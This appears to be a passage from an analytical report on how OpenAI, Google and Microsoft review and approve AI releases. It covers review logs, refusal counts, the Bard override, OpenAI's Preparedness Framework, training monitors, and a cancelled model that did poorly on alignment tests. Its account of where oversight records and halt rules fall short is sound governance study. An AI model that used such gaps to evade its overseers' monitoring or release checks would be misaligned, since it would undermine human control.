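The accounts of Murati, Sutskever and McCauley are therefore closer to one source than to three independent ones. Murati knew firsthand what Altman and Kwon had each told her, but not what Kwon had told Altman. Kwon might have said that review was probably not strictly required, and Altman might have been in a hurry and taken this as clearance. Any written advice from the legal department would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

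The episode is also the best sign that the safety board mattered to people inside OpenAI. If everyone had considered its review a formality, Altman would have had little reason to claim an exemption, and Murati little reason to refuse to rely on it. The claim about the GPT-4 enhancements is weaker evidence, because a chief executive may cite a committee's approval to reassure directors, as the mayor of New Haven used his citizens' commission, whether or not the committee can stop anything.

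### Why a veto count would have missed all three

The safety board could act only on what reached it, and readers would have learned nothing from a count of its vetoes about the three things that most worried the directors. The India test would have left no entry in the safety board's log at the time. GPT-4 Turbo, by Murati's account, would appear as an ordinary approval. If the safety board had refused the two GPT-4 enhancements, the count would include them, but it wouldn't show that the directors had been told they were approved.

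If OpenAI had kept a register of the safety board's decisions and their dates, and directors could have opened it without going through Altman, Toner could have used it during the meeting to check Altman's statement about the enhancements. This would have worked only if the register listed each feature separately. A single line recording that the safety board had approved GPT-4 would have seemed to confirm what Altman told the directors.

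The India test would have been harder to catch. Once the safety board had approved GPT-4, an undated register would not have shown that the test came first. Directors would have needed to compare the approval date with the date a member of the public first used the model, which Microsoft held. A joint committee therefore needs launch records from both companies, including records of small tests. Otherwise, one partner can release a model to users without the other's directors being able to tell.

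A record of the claimed exemption would have been useful for GPT-4 Turbo. If a model could skip review only after a named lawyer had recorded the reason, Murati could have looked up Kwon's opinion instead of comparing two conversations. The record might also have cleared Altman. A dated approval for GPT-4 Turbo would have left Molo little room to argue that nobody had reviewed it.

### How the directors found out

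The three episodes came to light in different ways, only one of them through the safety board's own paperwork. Toner asked for documents to check a specific claim. Nobody could have asked for the paperwork on the India test without knowing that the test existed, and the directors relied on an employee's remark for that. In the GPT-4 Turbo case, they relied on Murati's screenshots.

Paper records are much better for checking a statement someone has made than for finding out what someone left unsaid. A large part of the directors' complaint was that Altman hadn't told them things. Toner testified that she learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". McCauley told the court that the directors had little confidence that the information they received was good enough to make informed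 decisions. A register would have helped them most if they had received it before every meeting, because they wouldn't have needed to suspect something before looking at it.

The directors assembled their own file. Sutskever testified that one of them, most likely Adam D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. He sent his memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions disappear. He recalled no discussion among the directors about interviewing the people the memo named. Such a file can be accurate, but one unhappy executive had supplied most of its contents, and OpenAI's lawyers easily attacked it.

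The evidence was also hard to use in public. McCauley confirmed six incidents that contributed to Altman's dismissal, three of which concerned the safety board, yet the directors gave employees almost no explanation. On thezvi's reading of Hagey, they kept quiet largely to protect Murati, because so much of their information came from her. Employees sided with Altman, Microsoft worked to bring him back, and he returned within days. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat on the new board (Fortune, 2024). Murati turned against the directors and later testified that they had not followed a process people could trust. Better records might not have changed the outcome, since employees were about to sell shares in a tender offer and had other reasons to want Altman back. But the directors could have cited an official register without exposing the person who had confided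 in them.

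## Google's launch reviews and the Bard risk assessment

Google's reviewers are publicly known to have refused several projects, but no refusal by the Deployment Safety Board has been publicly confirmed. In 2018 Google published its AI Principles, which listed seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of AI it would not build, including weapons. Employees began reviewing products, research and customer deals against the principles, and Google executives later described some of the refusals in public. In 2023 Google used the same process to assess Bard, its rival to ChatGPT. Bloomberg reported that the head of the review team overruled her staff's finding that Bard wasn't ready.

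### Who reviewed and who decided

Google described three tiers of review in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). Specialists inside each product team formed the first tier. A central team called Responsible Innovation formed the second, along with separate committees for areas such as health and cloud computing. The hardest cases went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating group of senior product, research and business executives. According to Google's 2022 post *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, the council made the final decision on new applications that might affect several product areas. A dispute between reviewers and a product team could therefore go to a group that included product executives.

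Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to other businesses, had two committees of its own. Staff called the one for products Iced Tea and the one for custom deals Lemonaid. Google wrote that the deals committee had four senior executives, who all had to agree. A Reuters article reprinted in Claims Journal (2021) described a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, perhaps because it counted everyone who took part in the discussions. If Google's description is right, any one of the four executives could hold up a deal until someone more senior settled it.

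Google was less clear about whether reviewers in general could refuse a launch or only advise on it. Google wrote in an undated summary of the process that reviewers decide whether the company pursues an application. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes them as providing "launch guidance", which sounds more like advice.

Review also seems to have been partly voluntary, since a team "can request" it before launch, according to the 2022 post. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were an exception. In 2021 the council ruled that research on them could continue cautiously, but that Google should not launch any without a full AI Principles review.

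### The published numbers

Google published several totals but little about outcomes. Kent Walker, a senior vice president, gave the first total six months after Google published its principles, and VentureBeat reported it. The latest total in the table is from Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023).

| Period | Reviews | What Google wrote about outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2018 | More than 100 | Most fitted the principles; some led to changed research or a postponed product |
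| 2019 to 2022 | "Thousands" | Reviewers approve, approve with conditions or recommendations, or do not approve |
| 2022 | "Hundreds" | Most won approval if the team applied the reviewers' suggestions |
| 2023 | More than 500 | No breakdown with the figure |

These totals are hard to reconcile. Google wrote that reviews "more than doubled" in 2023, to more than 500, which suggests about 250 in 2022. But "thousands" since 2019 implies at least 2,000 in under four years, or more than 500 a year. The larger figure may include reviews by the Cloud and health committees, while the smaller ones cover only the central team. A refusal rate based on the known refusals would vary widely depending on which total was used.

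The 2022 statement about outcomes is the most useful because it suggests that reviewers asked for changes in most cases. But Google grouped conditions with recommendations, and only conditions count as modifications. Reviewers usually asked for something fairly mild, either fairness testing or a short public document describing a model or dataset.

### Refusals that became public

The best-documented refusals concern lending. In September 2020 a financial company wanted Google Cloud to help it use AI to decide whom to lend money to. Google Cloud expected credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. In October the deals committee voted unanimously against the project because a system that learned from past data could repeat discrimination against people of color and other groups.

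Lemonaid had already rejected three similar proposals in the previous year, including one from a credit card company and one from a business lender. Cloud's product committee had decided against a creditworthiness product in 2019 and reaffirmed the decision in mid-2020. Sales staff kept bringing such deals, perhaps because they misjudged the committee's standard or hoped that a custom project would fare better than a product. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who sat on both committees, and her counterpart in sales wanted a broader ruling. In October, the committee adopted a policy of rejecting all deals related to creditworthiness until Google could deal with the risk of bias. The policy remained in force at the end of 2021.

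After that, upstream influence should have made refusals of credit deals rare. A reader of the 2021 log could easily have thought the committee was weak, even though it had made its most far-reaching decision the year before. The earlier refusals provide the kind of visible starting point that Friedrich's rule requires.

In 2020 Google's Advanced Technology Review Council also held back new services that read emotions from faces, partly because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. Iced Tea then blocked Google's plan to add 13 emotions, including embarrassment and contentment, to a tool for sorting photos of people. It also reopened the review of the four expressions the tool had offered since 2015, and was considering replacing the service with one that would describe movements such as frowning without interpreting them.

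In 2018 Google Cloud's product reviewers proposed not selling general-purpose facial recognition, and the council backed them. The council later approved a much narrower tool for recognizing celebrities, which Google released. Andrew Moore of Google Cloud told Fortune (2022) that the danger of racial or ethnic bias also led Google to decline a customer's request for software to judge how stressed callers were from their breathing and tone of voice.

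Google's executives chose which of these cases to describe, so the list does not show how often reviewers refused. The cases show that the Cloud committees could turn down customers and revenue. They are weaker evidence about reviews of flagship models, because most concern custom deals or features of cloud products.

The closest example of a prominent launch refusal at Google is Imagen, a model that generates images from written descriptions. In 2022, Google decided not to release it without further safeguards, citing stereotypes in its images, such as a bias toward lighter skin. It also barred employees who were testing the model from generating images of people, which disappointed them, especially because rival models could do so. After researchers showed that an existing tool could detect realistic faces in generated images, Google allowed images of people without photorealistic faces.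 By the end of 2023, it had agreed to offer photorealistic people too, subject to strict testing and filters. Google attributes part of this caution to its AI Principles review, but doesn't say who decided to withhold Imagen or whether any executive had wanted to release it.

### The Bard assessment

Google opened a preview of Bard to the public in March 2023. The council's 2021 ruling required a full review of Bard before launch. The complaint that became public was that reviewers had assessed Bard and the head of their team had set their conclusion aside, not that Google had bypassed review.

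SiliconANGLE's *Google employees say Bard AI was pushed out despite ethical flaws* (2023) reports that Bloomberg published Google employees' accounts of Bard's launch on April 19. In February, one employee had written in an internal message, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard* reports that almost 7,000 people saw the message. Bard had given advice on scuba diving and landing a plane that could have killed anyone who followed it.

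In March, Jen Gennai, the founder and head of Responsible Innovation, overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team had concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a "Pathological Liar"*, another summary of Bloomberg's report, adds that Gennai had said some compromises might be necessary to launch sooner. Gennai said in a statement that the decision wasn't solely hers and that senior leaders from other groups had taken part. Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel said the company was "continuing to invest in the teams" that apply its AI Principles. In these statements, neither Gennai nor Gabriel disputed that the team's evaluation was negative.

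The outlets all relied on Bloomberg, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. According to 9to5Google, Bloomberg also reported that Google had told its ethics teams "not to get in the way" of generative AI tools. If that is right, reviewers had good reason to expect an objection to fail, and a lack of objections to later products would be poor evidence that those products were safe.

"Overruled" could describe two different events. Gennai could have sent the senior leaders her staff's evaluation along with her reasons for disagreeing, and they would have known about the dispute. Or she could have sent only a document with her own conclusion, and they would have read an approval from the head of the review team. In the second case, even an honest log might contain no override, because a review body's official recommendation is normally the one its head signs, and the company would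 have followed it.

The head of a team may have good reasons to disagree with its members. Google's 2022 risk framework defines a risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency, and reviewers also consider the harm of not launching. These all require judgment. In a hypothetical example, a team rates a chatbot's diving advice at 9 out of 10 for severity and 4 out of 10 for likelihood, for a score of 36, which is above the company's limit of 30. The head of the team thinks an on-screen warning will stop many users from relying on the advice and lowers the likelihood to 3, so the score falls to 27 and the launch passes. A real reviewer could have reasoned this way, because Bard did carry a warning that it might display inaccurate information.

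If the company keeps only the final version, the file contains a score of 27, a warning label and an approval. An auditor or director who read it would find nothing wrong. Toner's check at OpenAI worked because the documents differed from what Altman had told the board. In this example the documents would match the executives' account, and neither would show that the people who tested the product had recommended against launching it. Discovering that would require the earlier versions, or a reviewer willing and able to report the change.

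### Launch reviews since Bard

Google began reorganizing its review team, Responsible Innovation, before Bard, and by the end of 2022 had moved it into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. During 2023 Google increasingly merged its AI reviews into Enterprise Risk Management, its general system for handling business risks, to cope with more reviews and new laws. This merger may have helped reviewers, because the wider system has its own records and procedures. It may also have made ethical objections easier to set aside when no law was being broken.

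By February 2025, "executive reviewers" with expertise in responsible AI were assessing test results and risks before making launch decisions, according to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025). Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, has a Launch Review forum that "approves model releases" for the most powerful models, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Products built on the models go through separate reviews. The AGI Futures Council, which brings together senior managers and board members of Google's parent company, Alphabet, makes recommendations about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, but Google doesn't describe it as approving launches. Google's list of governance forums doesn't include the old Advanced Technology Review Council.

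Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026) sets rules for the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. If a model reaches one of the framework's capability thresholds, Google DeepMind may release it only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. For some thresholds, the same rule applies to risky uses inside the company.

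Google DeepMind doesn't identify this function. It may be the Launch Review forum, but the framework names no forum, officer or voting rule. The previous version, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), had no governance section. The new version's section is three sentences long and mentions "escalation procedures" without describing them. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called it "thin".

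Approval can also depend on what competitors do. When Google DeepMind judges the risk of misuse, it may consider whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little danger. This is sensible, but it means a competitor's launch could turn a refusal into an approval without any change to Google's model. A log would show this only if it gave the reason for each approval.

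Google discloses no release that reviewers refused and no change that they required, either in the accounts of launch governance in its 2025 and 2026 reports or in the framework. It describes safeguards that it added to Gemini 3 after testing, but not whether the Launch Review forum required any of them. If a model reaches a critical threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind aims to share information with governments, so officials could learn about a blocked model that the public never hears of.

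Google can also be late to publish documents about the models it releases. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without the safety report that normally accompanies a major model. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. About two weeks after the launch, outsiders still could not read the final assessment or any earlier version.

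## Microsoft's Sensitive Uses reviews

Microsoft has published clearer totals than Google for its AI reviews, but it has described fewer refusals. Its Sensitive Uses program, started in 2017, reviews uses of AI that could seriously harm people, both in Microsoft's own products and in projects for individual customers. The program is separate from Microsoft's joint board with OpenAI.

### How a case enters review

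Microsoft employees must report an AI system, even one with a harmless purpose, if its foreseeable use or misuse meets any of three triggers. The first is that it could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, for example by deciding which patients get care first. The second is that it could cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alarm in a factory might. The third is that it could restrict human rights, as cameras in a public square might restrict the right to assemble. Microsoft restated these triggers in its 2026 transparency report.

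Microsoft's undated training module *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* gives the most detailed account of the next steps. An employee submits the case through a central tool, which sends it to a Responsible AI Champ, a colleague who knows the company's AI rules. The Champ gathers the facts with the Office of Responsible AI, the central team that oversees the program, and looks for an earlier decision on a similar case. If there isn't one, or if the case needs more expertise, the Champ takes it to a working group of Aether, an internal advisory committee. The full committee can take up the hardest cases and advise the company's senior leaders, who decide the ones that are both novel and high-impact.

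Reviewers can ask for technical safeguards, staff training or a narrower project, and they have sometimes advised teams not to proceed. The module is unclear about whether the working group can refuse a project. It describes the group as giving "recommendations", but in its main example the group makes decisions. Microsoft's first transparency report, published in May 2024, uses firmer language. It describes a Sensitive Uses team that gives projects "mitigation requirements" after consulting a panel of specialists. Neither account explains what happens if a product team rejects a requirement.

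According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the Office of Responsible AI keeps a list of "restricted uses", to which Microsoft has added uses that the EU's AI Act prohibits. When Microsoft deploys another company's AI application, a use in a restricted category can't go ahead. Some proposals should therefore never reach the reviewers, and if a team drops an idea because of the list, the review log contains no refusal.

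### One request for face recognition

In the training module's example, a law enforcement agency wanted face recognition for three purposes: checking drivers' identities during traffic stops, checking people in at a prison, and identifying prisoners as they moved around the building. An employee submitted all three uses. The Champ, the Office of Responsible AI, the sales team and the customer assessed the risks together, and all three went to the working group.

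The group would not support using the technology in traffic stops because it was not mature enough to prevent its mistakes from causing serious harm, such as the arrest of the wrong person. It allowed a trial of the two prison uses on the condition that people kept control of the system, the prison trained its staff, and the customer came back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else.

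Microsoft explained its objections to the traffic-stop use, and the customer "decided not to pursue that scenario". A log could record this as a refusal, because the working group had already decided against it, or as a withdrawal, because the customer formally dropped the request. If the log had one line per customer, the whole request might appear as approved with changes, and a count of refusals would omit it.

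The module doesn't identify the agency in its example, but the case is probably one that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described in April 2019, or one very like it. Claims Journal reported that Microsoft had recently rejected a California agency's request to put face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. The system had learned mostly from pictures of white people and men, so Microsoft concluded that police would wrongly hold women and minorities more often. Smith's account was blunter than the module's. He recalled telling the agency that "this technology is not your answer", which sounds like a refusal. He also said that Microsoft had sold the technology to an American prison, according to Weiss (2019).

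### Other refusals and restrictions

In the same speech, Smith said Microsoft had also declined to install face recognition in the capital of a country that the nonprofit Freedom House rates as not free, because it feared the authorities would use the technology to suppress public assembly. He did not name the country, and Weiss does not report who at Microsoft made the decision.

On June 11, 2020, Smith announced that Microsoft would not sell face recognition to US police departments until a national law governed it. Amazon had announced a one-year halt to police use the day before, and IBM had left the market earlier that week (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*). Smith may have drawn on the reviewers' earlier work, but the timing suggests that public pressure mattered too, so the announcement is weak evidence of the reviewers'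 power. Like Google's credit policy, Microsoft's policy would also have made later refusals rarer.

The clearest example of reviewers holding back a Microsoft product is Custom Neural Voice, which can imitate a person's voice from a short sample. It could restore speech to people who had lost it, but also help someone fake a politician's voice. *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters article republished by Euronews, reports that the Sensitive Uses panel debated the software for more than two years and consulted Smith. In February 2021 the panel approved its full release on condition that Microsoft verify the consent of the person whose voice it copied, and that a team including trained Champs approve purchases. These conditions are modifications in the strict sense, and the length of the debate suggests that the product team could not ignore the panel. This account comes from Natasha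 Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, who was describing her own program.

Microsoft credits the Sensitive Uses review with these limits and later applied similar ones to its face recognition services. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), customers may not use the voice software to impersonate political figures in misleading ways, and government agencies must meet strict criteria before using face recognition.

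The 2025 report also clearly documents changes to Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and made radiologists approve each draft before it entered a patient's record. The team might have planned some of this anyway, but Microsoft presents the safeguards as responses to requirements. Microsoft is less specific about Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and manages calendars. Cowork went through Sensitive Uses review and asks for approval before sensitive actions, but Microsoft attributes that safeguard to the product team.

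These cases show the visible influence that Friedrich's rule requires. They are good evidence that Microsoft's reviewers could change a medical feature and delay a voice product. Microsoft has not described any refusal of a flagship product such as Copilot, its AI assistant.

### The published figures

In *Governing AI* (May 2023), Microsoft promised an annual report on its "policies, systems, progress, and performance" in managing AI. It has since published three such reports.

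| Period | Sensitive Uses cases | Share involving generative AI | Separate reviews of generative AI releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 300 | Nearly 70% | Not given |
| 2024 | Not given | 77% | More than 1,300 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | More than 450 | Not given | Nearly 2,500 |

The team received more than 900 cases between 2019 and the end of 2023, and the total had passed 1,900 by June 2026. More than 450 of those came in the year to June 2026, or almost two every working day. That leaves roughly 550 for the eighteen months from January 2024 to June 2025, or about 370 a year. The annual caseload therefore seems to have grown steadily since 2023, when the team received 300 cases.

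The figures in the last column come from a broader check that generative AI products and features go through before release, whether or not they meet a Sensitive Uses trigger. Some products probably go through both, so adding 450 and 2,500 together could count them twice. Microsoft calls Sensitive Uses cases "submissions" in some places and "reviews" in others, but the team first checks whether submissions meet the criteria, and those that don't might never get a full review.

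None of the three reports gives the number of Sensitive Uses cases that reviewers refused, restricted or changed, or that teams withdrew. The 2025 report also omits the total number of cases for its year. Microsoft does publish a breakdown for reports of possible security problems. Its security staff received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. In the 2026 report, Microsoft classified 28% of cases as not a vulnerability, 7.4% as not a safety harm and 4.5% as problems it could not reproduce. A similar table for Sensitive Uses would let readers calculate a refusal rate, as they can from the US surveillance court's published figures.

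### What 450 reviews can hide

If reviewers refused none of 450 cases, the refusal rate would be 0%. If they refused 90, it would be 20%. Microsoft could report "450+" reviews in either year, with the same shares for AI agents and custom projects. Refusals are only one of the missing numbers, as three imaginary programs show:

| Outcome | Approves everything | Changes most cases | Refuses one in five |
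|---|---|---|---|
| Approved as submitted | 450 | 50 | 90 |
| Approved with changes | 0 | 380 | 225 |
| Withdrawn | 0 | 20 | 45 |
| Refused | 0 | 0 | 90 |

The first two programs both have a refusal rate of 0%, but the second changes more than four-fifths of its cases.

Microsoft's examples don't narrow the range of plausible refusal rates much. The three reports follow five products through Sensitive Uses review, and all five were approved for at least a limited release. If reviewers refused 20% of cases and Microsoft had picked five at random, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none was a refusal (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Microsoft did not pick at random, since these are case studies of products it released.

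The disclosed refusals give only a very low minimum for the refusal rate. If both refusals Smith described are among the 1,900 cases since 2019, they make up about 0.1% of the total. The true rate could be many times higher, because Microsoft has no obligation to disclose refusals and its customers may not want it to.

### Review as early advice

Microsoft describes much of the reviewers' work as "hands-on counseling". Reviewers also write guidance on new technologies before the company has a formal policy, and in 2024 they drafted it for audio, image editing and AI agents. Microsoft cites Copilot for Security, which helps analysts investigate cyberattacks, as a product whose team submitted it for review early in development. Security analysts sometimes need to see malicious code or offensive text that a consumer product might hide, so the team let them choose when to view it.

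There is a good case for this approach. A reviewer who first sees a product a week before launch may have little choice but to approve or refuse it, while one who sees it a year earlier can help change the design more easily. The program also depends on employees reporting their own projects. If reviewers had a reputation for blocking products, some teams might persuade themselves that theirs met none of the triggers. A low refusal rate could therefore be a sign that the program works, and trying to raise it might discourage teams from reporting.

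But a reviewer could describe the job in the same words even if teams were free to ignore the reviewer's advice. Cases also don't always begin early. Reuters reported that Microsoft had already developed its voice software when the panel began its two-year debate. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, an advocacy group, told Reuters that company ethics committees could be the best option if they became transparent and independent, but did not think this was realistic.

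Microsoft could support its description of the program as "early advice" by publishing how long before the planned launch each case arrived. That description would be poor if most cases arrived in the final month and more plausible if they arrived a year ahead, though reviewers could still be giving advice that nobody followed.

The changes that reviewers require would be more informative. Suppose they required an average of six changes to each audio product before they issued their 2024 guidance, and two afterward. Teams might have learned what the reviewers wanted, or the reviewers might have become less strict. The safeguards in each product when it was first submitted would help show which happened. First submissions would include more safeguards if teams had learned, but would look much the same if reviewers had become less strict, with more of them passing without changes.

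Microsoft could also record how often teams rejected the reviewers' advice and what happened next. Suppose teams rejected it in 40 of the 450 cases. If all 40 products launched unchanged, the reviewers had little authority over teams that disagreed with them. If none launched until the team made the changes or a senior leader settled the dispute, the reviewers had substantial authority, even in a year with no refusals.

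## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its board committee

OpenAI has publicly delayed or cancelled important models, including a flagship, and has published detailed rules about who may stop a release. But in its announcements it doesn't give the total number of reviews or say whose objection stopped a release. Microsoft, by contrast, publishes how many cases its reviewers handle but describes few refusals.

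OpenAI has two bodies that review its most powerful models. The Safety Advisory Group is made up of staff who study test results and advise the chief executive. The Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, oversees the decisions that follow.

### What the advisory group can decide

OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group in December 2023, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, an online archive of AI policies. Under Appendix B of the April 2025 version, the chief executive or a designee appoints the members to renewable one-year terms. The same person appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. If members disagree, the chair's view can become the group's recommendation, and the executives might never hear the dissent.

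When it is unclear whether a model falls under the framework, the group itself decides, so a product team can't avoid review just by calling a major model a routine update. The group also approves the company's threat models, which describe how an AI system could lead to severe harm. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

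The group also judges from test results whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. Once a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. The group could therefore stop work without a veto by finding that a model is Critical, if the executives accept the finding and follow the rule.

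The group has only an advisory role in releases. It can support a launch, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and recommend others. It has no option to refuse a launch outright, and OpenAI wants the group's requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to launch and may accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's summary of the 2025 update describes the same division of work.

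Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". This rule is defensible because an executive may need to act in an emergency before a committee can meet, and because it makes clear who is responsible for the decision. But it also reduces the group's leverage. In the example of the product team and the reviewer, the team offered stronger safeguards because a refusal would have delayed it, and a group that can't cause delays gets fewer such concessions.

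OpenAI promised in the framework to document the reports that reach the group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. If it has kept that promise, its files contain a record of every time leadership departed from the group's advice. For major releases, OpenAI publishes the test results and its reasoning for the decision, but it did not promise to publish the group's recommendation. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information, and could spot an override by comparing the summary with what OpenAI launched. Some may be warier of telling others about an override since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust, which they dispute.

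### The August 2026 rewrite

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company's reason was that most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. The most concrete change that day was a new requirement for continuous automated monitoring during reinforcement learning on OpenAI's most capable models. The monitoring should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds roughly 20% to the computing power the training needs.

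OpenAI does not seem to have changed who makes the decision before it released Astra about two weeks later. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, the advisory group still recommends and leadership still decides. The card's definition of Critical hacking ability also matches the 2025 version almost word for word. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European law, refers readers to Appendix B for details of how the company governs releases.

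In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the rules when Astra arrived. It therefore had to work out adequate safeguards for a Critical model it already had. The halt ends when OpenAI has specified an adequate standard. This is a weakness in the rule because, unless the board steps in, the executives who must obey the halt also decide when it ends.

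### The board committee

The Safety and Security Committee began as a group that made recommendations to the full board. In September 2024, OpenAI turned it into an independent committee that oversees management. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named four members:

- Zico Kolter, the chair, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University
- Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora
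- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general
- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony

Of the committee's members, only D'Angelo was one of the directors who removed Sam Altman in 2023. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Altman also sat on the committee until he stepped down in 2024.

The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Kolter sits on that board but not on the board of the for-profit company. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, he can attend all the company's board meetings as an observer and see the information its directors receive about AI safety decisions. The committee also covers more issues than the advisory group. Kolter told O'Brien that it covers "the entire swath" of safety and security issues, including how chatbots affect people's mental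 health, which is outside the Preparedness Framework's three areas.

Under Appendix B of OpenAI's rules, the chief executive makes the final decision on a release, the committee can review that decision and demand reports, and the board may reverse it. In 2024 OpenAI described the power to delay a release as one that the committee holds "along with the full board". A director who wanted to stop a launch would therefore need to know about it in time and probably win over colleagues. Press coverage can give the impression that the committee has the final say. O'Brien, for example, wrote that it has the authority to halt the release of systems it finds unsafe.

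The Delaware Department of Justice's 2025 description, in which the committee itself can halt a release, best supports a stronger reading of its power. But Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements with Delaware and California largely confirmed powers his committee already had. Either the committee could halt releases before 2025 and OpenAI had understated its power, or the agreements added less than Delaware's description suggests. In either case, a launch goes ahead if the committee does nothing.

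The committee also depends on OpenAI's leadership to brief it on the safety tests for major releases, and the directors of 2023 received much of their information the same way. The committee can ask for more, but only if it knows what to ask for. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire its own staff, but that the commitments could also turn out to be "words on paper".

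One review by the committee is public. Before OpenAI released o1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering, the committee examined the company's launch criteria and safety test results. OpenAI didn't mention any change that the committee required, so the committee could have approved the launch as submitted or with changes.

### Kolter's refusal to say

In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release. How strongly this suggests that it never had depends on how likely he would have been to answer if it had. If a chair would decline 90% of the time when his committee had never intervened and 80% of the time when it had, because confidentiality covers both cases, someone who began with even odds would now think it 53% likely that the committee had never intervened. If a chair whose committee had intervened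 would decline only half the time, the figure rises to 64%. There is some support for this lower rate, since regulators had just made Kolter's oversight a central part of their agreements with OpenAI, and a single example would have reassured the public. But confirming one halt would make it harder to keep silent the next time, so a careful chair might always decline.

Kolter could have given a number without naming any product. Even saying that the committee had required changes to at least one release would have provided the visible case required under Friedrich's rule. He also answered before the events of 2026, so his answer doesn't show what the committee did about Astra.

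### The releases OpenAI stopped or delayed

OpenAI has announced several safety delays since the 2025 rules took effect.

| What stopped | Who explained it publicly | Trigger | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, July 2025 | Sam Altman | More tests before a release that nobody could undo | Under four weeks |
| Some frontier training, summer 2026 | OpenAI, as "we" | The Hugging Face breach | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
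| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI, as "we" | Possible Critical hacking ability | 27 days from announcement to launch |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | Poor results on alignment tests | Cancelled |

The first delay concerned a model whose weights anyone could download. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reported that OpenAI had already moved the launch once and had planned it for the following week when Altman postponed it indefinitely in a post on X. He wrote that the company needed time to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and that nobody could pull the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the model in early August 2025.

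Altman announced the delay, but he may have been acting on a recommendation, and he didn't say in his post whether anyone had objected to the original date. He promised more tests rather than a particular safeguard, so the delay alone isn't evidence of a modification. It does show that OpenAI would postpone a release days before its planned launch without a public incident forcing it to.

### The slowdown before Astra

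Two delays in the summer of 2026 had different causes. The first, a two-week training pause, followed the breach of Hugging Face and covered some of Astra's own training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company used the time to isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developers intend. It then resumed smaller work but held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra. On August 28 it restarted the large run it had paused, and it was still holding back some smaller experiments when it published the post on September 1.

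The breach did not involve Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that it involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and an unnamed model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

The second delay, which OpenAI announced on August 7, began with Astra's own test results. Earlier that week, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff told the Black Hat security conference that the company was already "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released the model on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations in a security program got the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days.

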